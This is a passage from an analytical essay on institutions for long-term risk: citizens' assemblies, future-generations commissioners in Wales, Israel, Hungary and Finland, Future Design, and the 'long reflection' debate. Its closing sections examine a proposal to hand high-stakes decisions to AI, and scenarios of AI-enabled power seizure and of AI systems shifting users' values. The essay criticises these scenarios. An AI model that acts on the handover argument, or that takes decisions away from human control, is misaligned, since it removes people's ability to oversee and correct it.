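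Organizers can reduce the effect of framing by having opponents approve the briefing papers together, and by letting members call their own witnesses and reject the question they are given. The residents who reviewed DNA research in Cambridge in 1976 questioned scientists on both sides. Two organizations with opposing interests could also run separate assemblies on the same question. If both assemblies reached the same conclusion, framing would be unlikely to explain it.

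### The lack of power

Governments and companies can ignore a recommendation they dislike, and a government can also hold an assembly to put off a decision. Less formal consultations have the same weakness. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked the public to comment on AI, and found that much of what people said never made it into policy. Companies have a similar record. In 2023 Anthropic used principles from about 1,000 Americans to train an experimental model, but Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote its new guidelines for its models in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts.

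The simplest remedy would be to make an assembly's decisions binding, but voters cannot remove its members, and most people never had a chance to take part. Karpf's complaint that nobody elected AI executives would then also apply to 100 people chosen by lot, although they would have no company to protect.

A better remedy is to require a response to an assembly's recommendations. Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, and its parliament must debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and explain why it rejects any of them. Ireland went further by letting the public decide in a referendum. Both methods give an assembly influence without letting it make the final decision. Neither exists at the global level, so a global assembly could only try to persuade governments and companies, which would remain free to refuse.

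### The four tests

Assemblies are not good at noticing new dangers. Somebody usually has to recognize a problem before anyone organizes an assembly about it, and the members learn mostly what the experts tell them. They can still push a known danger up the political agenda, as the Irish assembly did with the harm caused by the abortion ban. The Swiss assembly was less successful with uncontrollable AI. Many people feared it beforehand, but it hardly appears in the final proposals.

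Assemblies do much better at open moral argument. They bring in people who would otherwise have no say, and good moderation keeps discussion from making participants more extreme. The Irish assembly included women whom the law had affected, but only as witnesses. Foreigners and future generations usually have no seats even when a decision affects them.

The results of these assemblies and polls were not binding on their own. Irish voters approved one assembly's main recommendation in a binding referendum, while the French government and parliament adopted only part of what a French assembly proposed. No assembly on AI has yet led to a law or forced a company to change its plans.

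The Irish decision has lasted since 2018, and changing the constitution back would take another referendum. Macron broke his promise to the French convention within a year of making it. No comparable decision has yet been made about AI.

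## Public bodies that speak for future generations

People who have not been born cannot join a citizens' assembly, vote, protest or sue, so a few countries have appointed an official or a committee to speak for them. Such bodies might also correct a bias that harms the living. Voters tend to reward politicians for help after a disaster and hardly notice efforts to prevent one.

### Why prevention wins few votes

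The best-known evidence of this bias comes from American elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They checked whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when the government had spent more than usual there, allowing for national swings.

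Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. The party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent on relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. Healy and Malhotra discounted later benefits by 4% a year and assumed that defences lose 6% of their effect each year, so the saving is worth about a third less in each successive cycle. The savings in later cycles, $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, add up to about $15. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

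Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters' short memories do not explain the result. Who received the money mattered more. Direct payments to individuals won votes, but relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that benefited them personally.

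The $15 is also an average. Governments presumably chose the most urgent projects first, so an extra dollar would achieve less. Voters may also reward prevention they can see. In the late 1990s a federal programme gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to work with local businesses on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes.

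Such voters are not necessarily foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) shows that disasters can affect elections even when voters are rational, because a crisis gives them new information about their leaders. Voters' gratitude can also last. After floods in eastern Germany in 2002, the governing party gained about seven points in the affected areas, and about a quarter of that gain remained three years later. But politicians have the same incentive whether voters are foolish or poorly informed. A government that prevents an engineered plague would have even less to show voters than one that builds a levee, because they have never seen such a plague.

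### The Welsh Act

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, the first law of its kind, requires Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. These bodies set their own objectives, which contribute to seven goals, including a prosperous, a healthier and a globally responsible Wales. They must also take account of five "ways of working", which are to think long term, prevent problems, involve the people affected, collaborate, and consider how one objective affects others.

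The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and can formally review their work. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, explains that this review power is weak. A public body must cooperate with a review and respond to its recommendations, but it need not follow them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, used the power twice, and her successor, Derek Walker, had not used it when the committee reported in March. His office has since listed a review called Project Ynni (Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review*, 2026).

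The commissioner has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The Welsh government provides the money, so ministers control the budget of an official who is supposed to criticize them. New accounting rules also prevent the office from saving up for reviews, which are expensive.

Courts offer little more. The legal scholar Caer Smyth told the committee that judges could probably check whether a public body had followed the required steps, but these duties concern procedure rather than results. Campaigners said nobody had yet successfully challenged a decision under the Act. The government called the lack of enforceable rights an "intentional policy choice" because it wanted to change how officials think rather than punish them.

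### The M4 relief road

Supporters often cite the cancellation of a motorway as the Act's main success. The Welsh government had planned a £1.4 billion M4 relief road around Newport, across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. Howe objected that the road was a "short-term, 20th century solution" that did not fit the Act's aims (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in June 2019, even though the inspector who led a public inquiry had supported it.

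The Act probably did not make the difference. According to the BBC (2019), the cabinet had decided in April that Wales could not afford the road. The BBC's political editor pointed to the recent change of Labour leader, since Drakeford had always been less keen on the project than his predecessor. But besides cost, Drakeford attached "very significant weight" to the damage to the Gwent Levels, in a passage quoted in Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019).

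A leader who disliked an unaffordable road might well have cancelled it without the Act. But the Act gave opponents an official ally and a legal standard to appeal to, which may have made the decision easier to defend.

The decision is now under pressure. Labour lost power in 2026 and in October called for work on a relief road to begin (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). The new Plaid Cymru government has ruled out the old route but is starting an 18-month study of options that could include a new motorway, according to a BBC report quoted in *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026). Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*), but he could not do much more.

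### What official reviews found

Reviewers have reached similar conclusions about the Act for years. In 2021 a parliamentary committee complained that public bodies had to work through too many overlapping partnerships, and the 2026 committee found that little had changed. The Auditor General for Wales wrote in 2025 that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing long-term planning, but not producing the system-wide change it was meant to bring. Walker told the 2026 committee that Wales was not on track to achieve its seven goals.

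The committee also heard from nearly 350 citizens. Few knew of the Act, but they liked its aims once somebody explained them. Many felt that public bodies ignored their views. Mick Antoniw, a committee member who had scrutinized the original bill, warned that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported.

The Auditor General recommended that the government protect spending on prevention and find out how much public bodies invest in it. The government rejected this, arguing that local institutions should control their own budgets and that prevention is hard to separate from other work. These are reasonable administrative arguments, but the rejection also shows that a legal duty to think ahead does not remove the political pressures that Healy and Malhotra measured.

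Defenders of the Act say cultural change takes decades, and the government's own plan allowed twenty years. They may be right, but the Act's effects are very hard to measure because there is no Wales without it for comparison. The committee proposed a modest reform that would let the commissioner take public bodies to court when their decisions conflict with the Act. It wants any changes in place before the 2030 election.

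### Israel, Hungary and Finland

| Body | Main powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Demand information, delay bills | Created in 2001, vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Investigate complaints, intervene in court cases | Created in 2007, reduced to a deputy's post in 2012 |
| Wales's commissioner | Advise, review, require a response | Created in 2015, still in place |
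| Finland's Committee for the Future | Study long-term questions, reply to a government report | Created in 1993, permanent since 2000 |

The Israeli parliament appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, as its first and only commissioner for future generations. He could ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, and near the end of a session a delay could be enough to stop it. Members of parliament came to see him as an expensive obstacle to their own work. The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop told the Welsh committee that his post was a warning against giving commissioners too much power.

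Hungary's ombudsman, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He investigated citizens' complaints and could ask a court to stop activities that harmed the environment. In 2012, a new constitution merged his office into a single ombudsman's office. The advocate for future generations is now a deputy ombudsman who has fewer staff and must act mostly through a superior.

Finland's committee consists of 17 members of parliament. Once each electoral term, the government gives parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee writes parliament's reply. It also studies new technologies, and in 2021 it questioned GPT-3, an early AI language model, at a hearing. It rarely deals with bills, so it seldom obstructs legislation.

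Governments abolished or weakened the two bodies with real power, while the two that can only advise have lasted. Power may make such bodies more vulnerable, but four cases are very few and there are other explanations. Israel's commission owed a lot to one politician, Tommy Lapid, whose party lost all its seats in 2006. In Hungary, a government with a two-thirds majority was weakening many independent institutions, and the ombudsman for ethnic minorities lost rank in the same way. The government might have weakened Fülöp's office even if the office had been powerless.

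Finland's committee also benefits from having members from all the main parties. Politicians who wanted to abolish it would be abolishing their own or their colleagues' seats. One former chairman, Jyrki Katainen, later became prime minister. The Israeli and Hungarian officials watched over parliament or government from outside and had fewer political allies to defend them.

An institution with real power to protect future generations can also survive if it is well established. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Within months, parliament raised its target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55% to 65%. Nobody abolished the court, which had decades of public respect and constitutional protection, and several of the people who brought the case were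 young but already alive. A new office that represents only people not yet born has none of these advantages.

### The UN Declaration on Future Generations

In September 2024, members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, attached to a longer agreement called the Pact for the Future. They promised to protect the needs and interests of future people and to consider them more when making policy. The Declaration is not legally binding, and it only takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint an envoy for future generations. The General Assembly is due to carry out the first full review in the session that begins in September 2028.

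The Declaration has had few clear effects so far. The European Union got its first commissioner responsible for fairness between generations in December 2024, but the president of the European Commission had announced the post a few days before the UN adopted the Declaration. Another document attached to the same pact, on digital technology, has had a clearer result. In August 2025, the General Assembly used it as the basis for a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but cannot make rules.

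### Future Design

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have developed Future Design, a method that needs no new office. Some participants in a discussion play people living decades from now and argue for what those people would want.

In an experiment published in 2017 as *Negotiating with the Future*, Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues put students in groups of three, each representing a generation. A group could share either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. Four generations that always took the larger sum would earn 9,000 yen in total and leave nothing for the fifth. If they always took the smaller sum, they would earn 10,800 yen and leave the fifth the same choice the first had. The smaller sum was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups, compared with 60% of groups in which the researchers had asked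 one member to speak for later generations.

One reserved vote could explain nearly all of this improvement, even if the speaker for the future convinced nobody. As a rough calculation, suppose that groups decided by majority and members made up their minds independently. A 28% success rate would then mean that each person had about a 35% chance of favouring the smaller sum. If one member were certain to favour it, the group would need only one of the other two to agree, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.65², or about 58%. The students actually decided by discussion, so persuasion may still have worked, but the result is weak evidence that it did.

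How well the method works has also depended on where researchers tried it. In Bangladesh, Saijo and colleagues found that adding one speaker for the future did little among city dwellers, most of whom put their own earnings first. Another procedure worked better. Every member imagined belonging to the next generation, said what they would want the present group to do, and then voted as themselves. Because this procedure gives nobody a reserved vote, its results are better evidence that imagining the future can change people's choices.

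Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, first used Future Design in 2015 to help plan for the year 2060. Some groups of residents discussed the plan as themselves, and others spoke as residents of 2060. The first groups mostly wanted solutions to current problems, such as free medical care for children, while those speaking for 2060 were more willing to take on difficult long-term projects. The groups then negotiated a joint list, and more than half of its measures came from those speaking for 2060.

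The town also used the approach for its water supply. Residents who had wanted lower bills came to support raising them by about 6% to replace old pipes, the kind of prevention that American voters failed to reward. But the residents had spent a lot of time learning about the pipes, and this may have influenced them as much as imagining the future did. In 2019 the town set up an office to use the method in its planning.

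### Who authorizes a voice for the unborn

People who do not yet exist cannot elect anyone to represent them. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has a foreword by "Ameerah", a ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks readers for being bold and taking difficult decisions. The commissioner's office invented her, so she was unlikely to complain that they had been too bold or had protected the wrong things. Any spokesperson for future people, however sincere, is equally free to decide what those people would say.

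A defender can compare the commissioner to a guardian whom a court appoints for a baby, because the guardian's role is legitimate even though the baby did not choose the guardian. But a court can judge a guardian by how the child fares, and the child can eventually object. A commissioner's authority has to come from the living voters whose parliament created the post, and those voters can take it away.

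How much this matters depends on what the commissioner asks for. Future people will almost certainly want to avoid a deadly plague, but it is much less clear whether the people of Newport in 2060 would prefer an undisturbed wetland or a faster journey to work. A commissioner who speaks only for the most basic interests needs to guess very little, but can say little about most of what governments do.

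None of the four bodies had the kind of veto over elected officials that Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari consider incompatible with democracy. Even the Israeli commissioner could delay parliament but not overrule it. Future Design avoids the problem by leaving the final choice to living people after they hear from a neighbour who speaks for the future, but its weakness is that they can ignore the neighbour.

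### Slow institutions and fast technology

These bodies mostly deal with problems that develop slowly, such as pollution, pensions and public health. Finland's committee responds to one major government report every four years, which is longer than the time since the first open letter asking for a pause in AI development. The Welsh commissioner publishes a major report once every parliamentary term, and proposed changes to the Welsh Act could take until 2030.

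Speaking for the unborn may also be the wrong remedy for the risks of fast-moving technologies. If an engineered virus or an uncontrollable AI system could cause a catastrophe within ten years, most of the people in danger are already alive, and most can vote. But politicians lack a reason to spend money on prevention before anything has gone wrong. A commissioner could still help by making prevention more visible, but would be acting for present voters as much as for their descendants.

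No body of this kind is known to have changed a decision about nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or frontier AI. Wales has come closest to trying. In November 2026 Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner, asked the government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A countryside charity joined the call in December because of the environmental effects (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). A pause would protect Welsh land, water and electricity, but it would hardly affect how powerful AI systems become, because companies could build the same data centres in England.

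### The four tests

These bodies exist mainly to look ahead, and Finland's committee has examined new technologies for three decades. Its members can put a danger on parliament's agenda, which an academic with the same worry usually cannot. But nothing suggests that any of these bodies noticed a major technological danger before scientists did. The Welsh call for a pause on data centres came after the AI boom was well under way.

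These bodies do more for open moral argument. Howe argued publicly that a road was unfair to people not yet born, and residents of Yahaba discussed what they owed their successors over something as ordinary as a water bill. However, future generations cannot correct what others say for them. In Wales, few people know that the argument is taking place.

None of the four bodies could make a binding decision. Their influence depended on ministers, parliaments or courts, and the road decision in Wales was binding only because Drakeford had the authority to make it. Germany's court did require parliament to act for the future, but it based its ruling on the rights of living people.

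Finland has kept its committee for more than thirty years, and the Welsh Act has outlasted the government that passed it. Israel and Hungary kept their stronger bodies for less than a decade. The decision against the M4 relief road has lasted seven years, but the party that made it has now changed its mind.

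## The proposal of a long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe, would settle its deepest moral questions before taking irreversible steps such as colonizing other star systems or redesigning the human body. Commissioners for future generations and citizens' assemblies can influence particular decisions, such as whether to build a road or pass a law, but they are unlikely to settle what would make the distant future good. No government has adopted the proposal, and most of the debate about it has been among philosophers, economists and AI researchers.

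### Safety first, then reflection

Ord's plan for humanity in *The Precipice* has three phases. People would first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. They would then reflect, for centuries or more, and only afterwards try to achieve humanity's full potential. Ord wants people to be confident, though not certain, about their general direction before each bold step that could lock in a large part of the future. He told an interviewer that looking so far ahead shows which questions people can "set aside for later". For now, they only have to avoid the outcomes that are clearly among the worst.

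Safety has to come first because risks add up over such a long time. If every century were as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, humanity would have about a one in 80 million chance of surviving 10,000 years. If it faced only natural risks, which he estimates at one in 10,000 per century, the chance would be 99%.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, imagined a longer reflection in an interview quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020). Ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable. If humanity lasts a billion years, that is equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

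MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* describes a long reflection in which different societies would try different ways of living and people could move fairly freely between them. This would give some evidence about which societies are better. International rules would stop any one culture from dominating the rest. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes and criticizes this description.

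He has since proposed a looser goal called "viatopia", a state of society in which existential risk is very low, many moral views flourish, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. *Why Viatopia is Important* describes one way to approach it, a global constitutional convention that delegates keep extending as they discover more questions to consider. It is easier to imagine governments accepting this, because nobody would have to commit to 10,000 years at the start.

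### Unrecognized moral catastrophes

The main reason to reflect for so long is that people may be doing something terrible without knowing it. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, turned this worry into an argument. He defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious, happens on a large scale, and involves many members of society. His first argument has three premises:

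1. People can do grave wrong while sincerely believing that they are doing right.
2. Almost every past society did so.
3. Present societies are in much the same position as past ones.

Therefore present societies are probably doing grave wrong too.

The first premise assumes that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and Williams says he is writing mainly for people who accept this. Someone who does not accept it could still worry that they hold values they would give up if they knew more.

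To support the second premise, Williams challenges readers to name one earlier society that avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. He admits that he is not a historian, but the challenge is hard to meet. However, at least some people usually recognized these wrongs at the time. Enslaved people, for example, knew that slavery was bad for them. In such cases, the people in power needed to listen to their victims more than they needed centuries of reflection.

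The third premise is the most doubtful. Modern societies have recognized that slavery was wrong, which suggests that their moral judgment has improved. Williams replies that the Romans could have said the same about human sacrifice. They were proud of having abolished it, and this was real progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. A society that has corrected some of its moral mistakes still cannot tell how many it has yet to discover.

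Apparent moral progress is also weaker evidence of real improvement than it seems. Each generation judges its ancestors by its own values, so it would see improvement even if values changed at random. But this also weakens Williams's argument, because if values merely drift, the disapproval of future generations would not prove that people today are wrong.

A better reason to doubt the third premise is that many societies now have a free press, elections and courts, through which victims can complain, so some kinds of wrong are probably less likely to go unnoticed. These institutions give little protection to those who cannot complain, such as animals, future people and perhaps conscious AI systems, so any undiscovered catastrophe is more likely to involve them. The reply about progress therefore only narrows the argument.

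Williams's second argument does not depend on history. Suppose someone is 95% sure that each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or eating meat, is not a moral catastrophe. If the doubts are independent, the chance that none of the 15 is a catastrophe is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. Some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance would fall to 25%. It would rise if the mistakes tended to occur together, for example because they all followed from one false theory. The exact figure means little, but someone can be confident about each practice and still have good reason to suspect that at least one is a catastrophe.

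These arguments support reflection much better than they support a long halt. Williams wants societies to learn faster and get better at changing course. He would accept large sacrifices for this, and he recommends that laws expire unless people who have lived under them renew them. He rejects doing as little as possible because it would leave the next generation just as ignorant. If a catastrophe is already under way, its victims also need help long before a 10,000-year debate could end.

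### Separating deliberation from competition

Rivals who fear losing have little time to reflect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worries that competition also changes what people value, because they adopt whatever beliefs help them win. After many years, they might no longer want what they wanted at the start.

One remedy is for rivals to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. Christiano thinks this would be very difficult, because the truce would have to cover economic development as well as war. He proposes instead to let competition continue but keep it from affecting deliberation. Each party's AI systems would earn money, fight any wars and protect its people, who could take their time deciding what to do with their resources.

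This would work only if the AI systems really served their owners and were about as capable as rivals' systems. The owners' systems would also have to protect them from manipulation without cutting them off from good arguments. Christiano has no clean solution to this, because the same conversation can be part of an honest debate or an attempt to control someone. He also admits that competition is a useful check on bad reasoning. Without it, people could put enormous resources into a project that nobody would want if they thought about it properly.

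A full truce would have to make cheating unattractive. Suppose two equal rivals will each get half of whatever is at stake if they keep the truce. A rival that breaks it gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if the other side stops it. A rival then gains on average by breaking the truce if its chance of success is above 50%. With ten equal rivals the threshold falls to 10%, so a truce among many parties needs much better monitoring.

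This calculation assumes that having everything is worth ten times as much as having a tenth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote for the research group Forethought, suggests that it is worth less than that. If AI creates enormous wealth, a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. That makes a truce more realistic, though a government that wants to dominate its rivals may still prefer the gamble.

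Space could make cheating very tempting. The same paper estimates that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of ten billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would use less energy than the sun produces in a minute. It also suggests that whoever settled a star system first could defend it fairly easily. Nobody could catch such probes after launch, so the other parties would have to prevent them from being launched.

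Stocker thinks a truce would collapse because everyone would expect someone else to break it. That is too pessimistic if attempts to break it are likely to fail, but the length of the truce also matters. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks it successfully, it will probably last ten years but has practically no chance of lasting 10,000. Christiano has in mind ten years or more, perhaps as long as a generation, which is far more plausible.

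### The argument from philosophical difficulty

A generation may not be long enough. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-term future depends on many philosophical questions that people find very hard. One is which beings are conscious, and another is whether it is good to create additional happy people. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, considers several ways in which a world with advanced AI could still get the answers right:

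- People answer the questions first and build the answers into AI.
- People work out how philosophical reasoning itself works, a subject called metaphilosophy, and build AI that can do it.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or simulates people doing it.
- Everyone stops developing new technology after AI arrives but before settling space, and then thinks for thousands or millions of years.
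- People build AI that stays under human control, and answer the questions later with its help.

Dai considers none of these easy. The fourth is the long reflection, and he wrote in the comments on his post that it would probably take at least a hundred years.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was most optimistic about controllable AI. He argued that if the people in charge of it cared about philosophy and avoided unnecessary risks, they could leave the hard questions until they had better tools. AI could help its overseers understand ethics, so it would not have to understand ethics at the start. Shah said he was very uncertain about this.

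Dai replied that an obedient AI could still damage its users' values if somebody used it for propaganda, or if its questions and suggestions gradually changed how they thought. Companies would also compete to give customers what they wanted, and many customers would not care about philosophy. If AI obeyed the companies instead, a few people would have enormous power, which might corrupt them. Shah answered that people already face most of these problems without AI, and that AI could also help solve them.

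Much depends on whether AI will speed up philosophy as much as technology. Dai doubts it, because people do not understand philosophical reasoning well enough to teach it. Shah suspects that AI might improve philosophy more, because humans are barely capable of it and so leave more room for improvement, but he called this intuition fragile. Dai's view seems stronger, because engineers can test machines and mathematicians can check proofs, but there is no agreed way to check a moral theory.

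But the questions may matter less than Dai fears. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that reaching a pretty good future might require far fewer answers than reaching the best possible one. Dai accepted that humanity could be lucky in this way but did not want to rely on it. In a separate exchange with Christiano, he guessed that people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from mistakes that wise people could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. None of these figures is based on data, but even Christiano's would make bad deliberation one of the largest problems in the world.

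### Objections to a long halt

Hanson (2021), an economist, objects in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that irreversible change is far more common than the proposal assumes, because many small choices add up over a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a true world government, with much more control over people's lives than is needed to prevent a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, perhaps forever.

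The danger of an unwise world authority is a good reason to reject a halt on all irreversible change, but Ord proposes only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from ruining everyone's future. A ban on sending probes to other stars, for example, would interfere with very few people. The halt could also expire automatically unless people renewed it, as Williams recommends for other laws, so that a small group could not keep it going. These limits answer much of Hanson's objection, but the drawback is that values, customs and economies would keep changing while people reflected.

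Some of the disagreement is about what people should want. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* includes a reply that Hanson does not particularly want the distant future to follow present human values, so he has less reason to accept the drawbacks of protecting them. Someone who does want this could agree with him about the drawbacks and still favour a limited halt.

Stocker argues that the phases are in the wrong order. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and ending other risks might require changes to human biology. These are the sort of decisions that the reflection is supposed to examine. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same doubt about treating safety and reflection as separate stages. This is a serious problem for Ord's plan as a strict sequence, but less serious for a plan in which people choose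 the most reversible safety measures they can and think about the rest as they go. For example, governments can withdraw from a test ban, but they might never be able to dissolve a world government.

Even a perfect reflection might not end in agreement. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought some good ways of life are incompatible. Athens had broad political participation and more personal freedom, while Sparta had discipline and shared military duty, but no city could have had all of these fully. More thinking might clarify such conflicts without resolving them.

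That would defeat a search for one best plan, but people could still benefit from learning which plans are terrible by almost everyone's standards. They could also divide resources so that different groups could live by different values. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* discusses with Dai whether a good future needs philosophical agreement at all, or only well-designed institutions.

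Delay also has drawbacks. Christiano guesses that each year of waiting to settle space loses about a billionth of the value of the future. Waiting 10,000 years would then lose about 0.001%, and a reflection that improved the result by even 1% would gain a thousand times as much as the delay lost. The people who live through the delay might see it differently. Williams cites Bostrom's remark that a one-year delay in curing old age would kill more people than live in Canada. Stocker thinks a reflection would have to consider changes such as very long lives, so a strict halt might hold back the cure. Some 500 generations would then give up benefits for people further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are from us.

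The last objection is that people form values by living as well as by arguing. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that work, trade and competition reward people for noticing facts and reasoning carefully. Without economic growth, people would fight over fixed resources and use moral arguments as weapons. A commenter adds that many people commit to a cause because they see an urgent wrong, and that they might develop quite different values in a world with no urgent problems.

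The author concedes that MacAskill may not intend to stop growth, and his proposed experiments in living would supply some of the missing experience. But if people need to confront real problems to think well about ethics, a sheltered reflection could produce worse answers than an untidy one that continues alongside ordinary life.

### Letting AI help with the reflection

The long reflection assumes that humanity will have plenty of time, but AI may soon leave very little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the speed of history, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper also describes a hypothetical past century in which technology arrived at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, leaving people a tenth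 of the time to think about each new development.

AI could also speed up the long reflection. Stocker repeats an estimate that a computer the size of a planet could perform, in one second, a million times as many operations as all human brains in history. The reflection might then take only days if moral philosophy is mostly computation, but he doubts that it is. People would also have to decide what AI to build and whether to trust it, and these choices already involve many of the questions they want it to answer.

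The Forethought paper makes a more modest proposal, that AI could check facts and arguments, forecast the effects of policies, and eventually help with philosophy. AI mediators already help small groups find common ground. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging, but the result concerns factual beliefs. The paper warns that AI could argue just as skilfully for falsehoods, and that people might respond by distrusting good advice as well.

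It also argues that people cannot leave every problem to a future AI system that does what they want, because somebody might use a less capable system to seize power first. Rivals can agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but once one of them has won, it would have no reason to agree. The paper therefore recommends making some agreements early, including a temporary ban on sending probes beyond the solar system without wide approval. This ban would be a long reflection on a small scale, limited to one irreversible step and much easier to monitor than a halt on everything.

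AI could instead end reflection. A dictator with a loyal automated army would need few human supporters, and could copy the regime's values unchanged into each new generation of machines. Even well-meaning people have little idea what to aim for. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, as a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

### Handing over the decisions

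*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote while visiting Forethought, goes much further. The essay argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because it could be more virtuous than people, understand difficult problems better, and decide fast enough to keep up with events. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI that revises its values in response to good arguments, because fixing today's human values forever could make today's mistakes permanent.

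The essay compares three futures. In one, AI finds the correct values and acts on them. In another, no correct values exist, and AI finds a compromise among the views that people would hold after careful thought. In the third, people muddle through much as they do now. The author guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so muddling through would achieve less than 1% of what is possible. The argument depends heavily on these guesses, and someone who thinks ordinary human choices would capture half of the possible value has far less reason to give them up.

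The essay sets six conditions for a handover. The AI systems must have no hidden aims, be good at philosophy, and have fairly stable preferences while remaining willing to revise their values. They must also be intelligent enough for the decisions people give them and have proved themselves on smaller ones, such as running a company. The author does not think current systems meet these conditions.

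The obvious objection to handing the choice to someone else is that it ends the collective decision-making that reflection was meant to improve. If humanity's problem is poor judgment, a handover may produce better results without making humanity any wiser. People would no longer make the decisions or have to justify them to one another.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that good results matter more than who produces them. A beginner with a veto over a chess champion's moves would only make the champion play worse. Humans could also keep control of the solar system and leave more distant resources to AI. If digital minds become conscious and vastly outnumber people, leaving humans in charge would exclude almost everyone the decisions affect.

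The comparison with representatives is weak, because voters can remove them. The comparison with chess leaves out the main difficulty, which is that people would be asking AI to decide what counts as a good future, whereas everyone already agrees on what counts as winning at chess. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI has become better at philosophy than the best humans. But if human moral judgment is as unreliable as the argument requires, the philosophers may approve a system that shares their mistakes. Asking several companies' AI systems to agree would help less than it seems if they had all learned from similar material.

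The point about digital minds is stronger. If they can suffer, a decision that ignores them is hardly a good collective decision. But giving AI political rights, as the author suggests, could be hard to reverse. The Forethought paper warns that a rule of one vote per AI would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. The essay also proposes that people be able to take back control through a legal process, but they could hardly do so after becoming a tiny minority of voters.

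Humans could keep the final decision and use AI as an adviser. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people would ignore the most important advice, since they often do not want to correct serious moral mistakes. They might, but the power to ignore advice also protects them when the advice is bad, and nobody can yet tell good advice from bad reliably enough to give up that power. The question has begun to reach a wider public. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in Time magazine on 1 December 2026, Marshall (2026) warned that key decisions across society might soon pass from humans to machines.

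### The four tests

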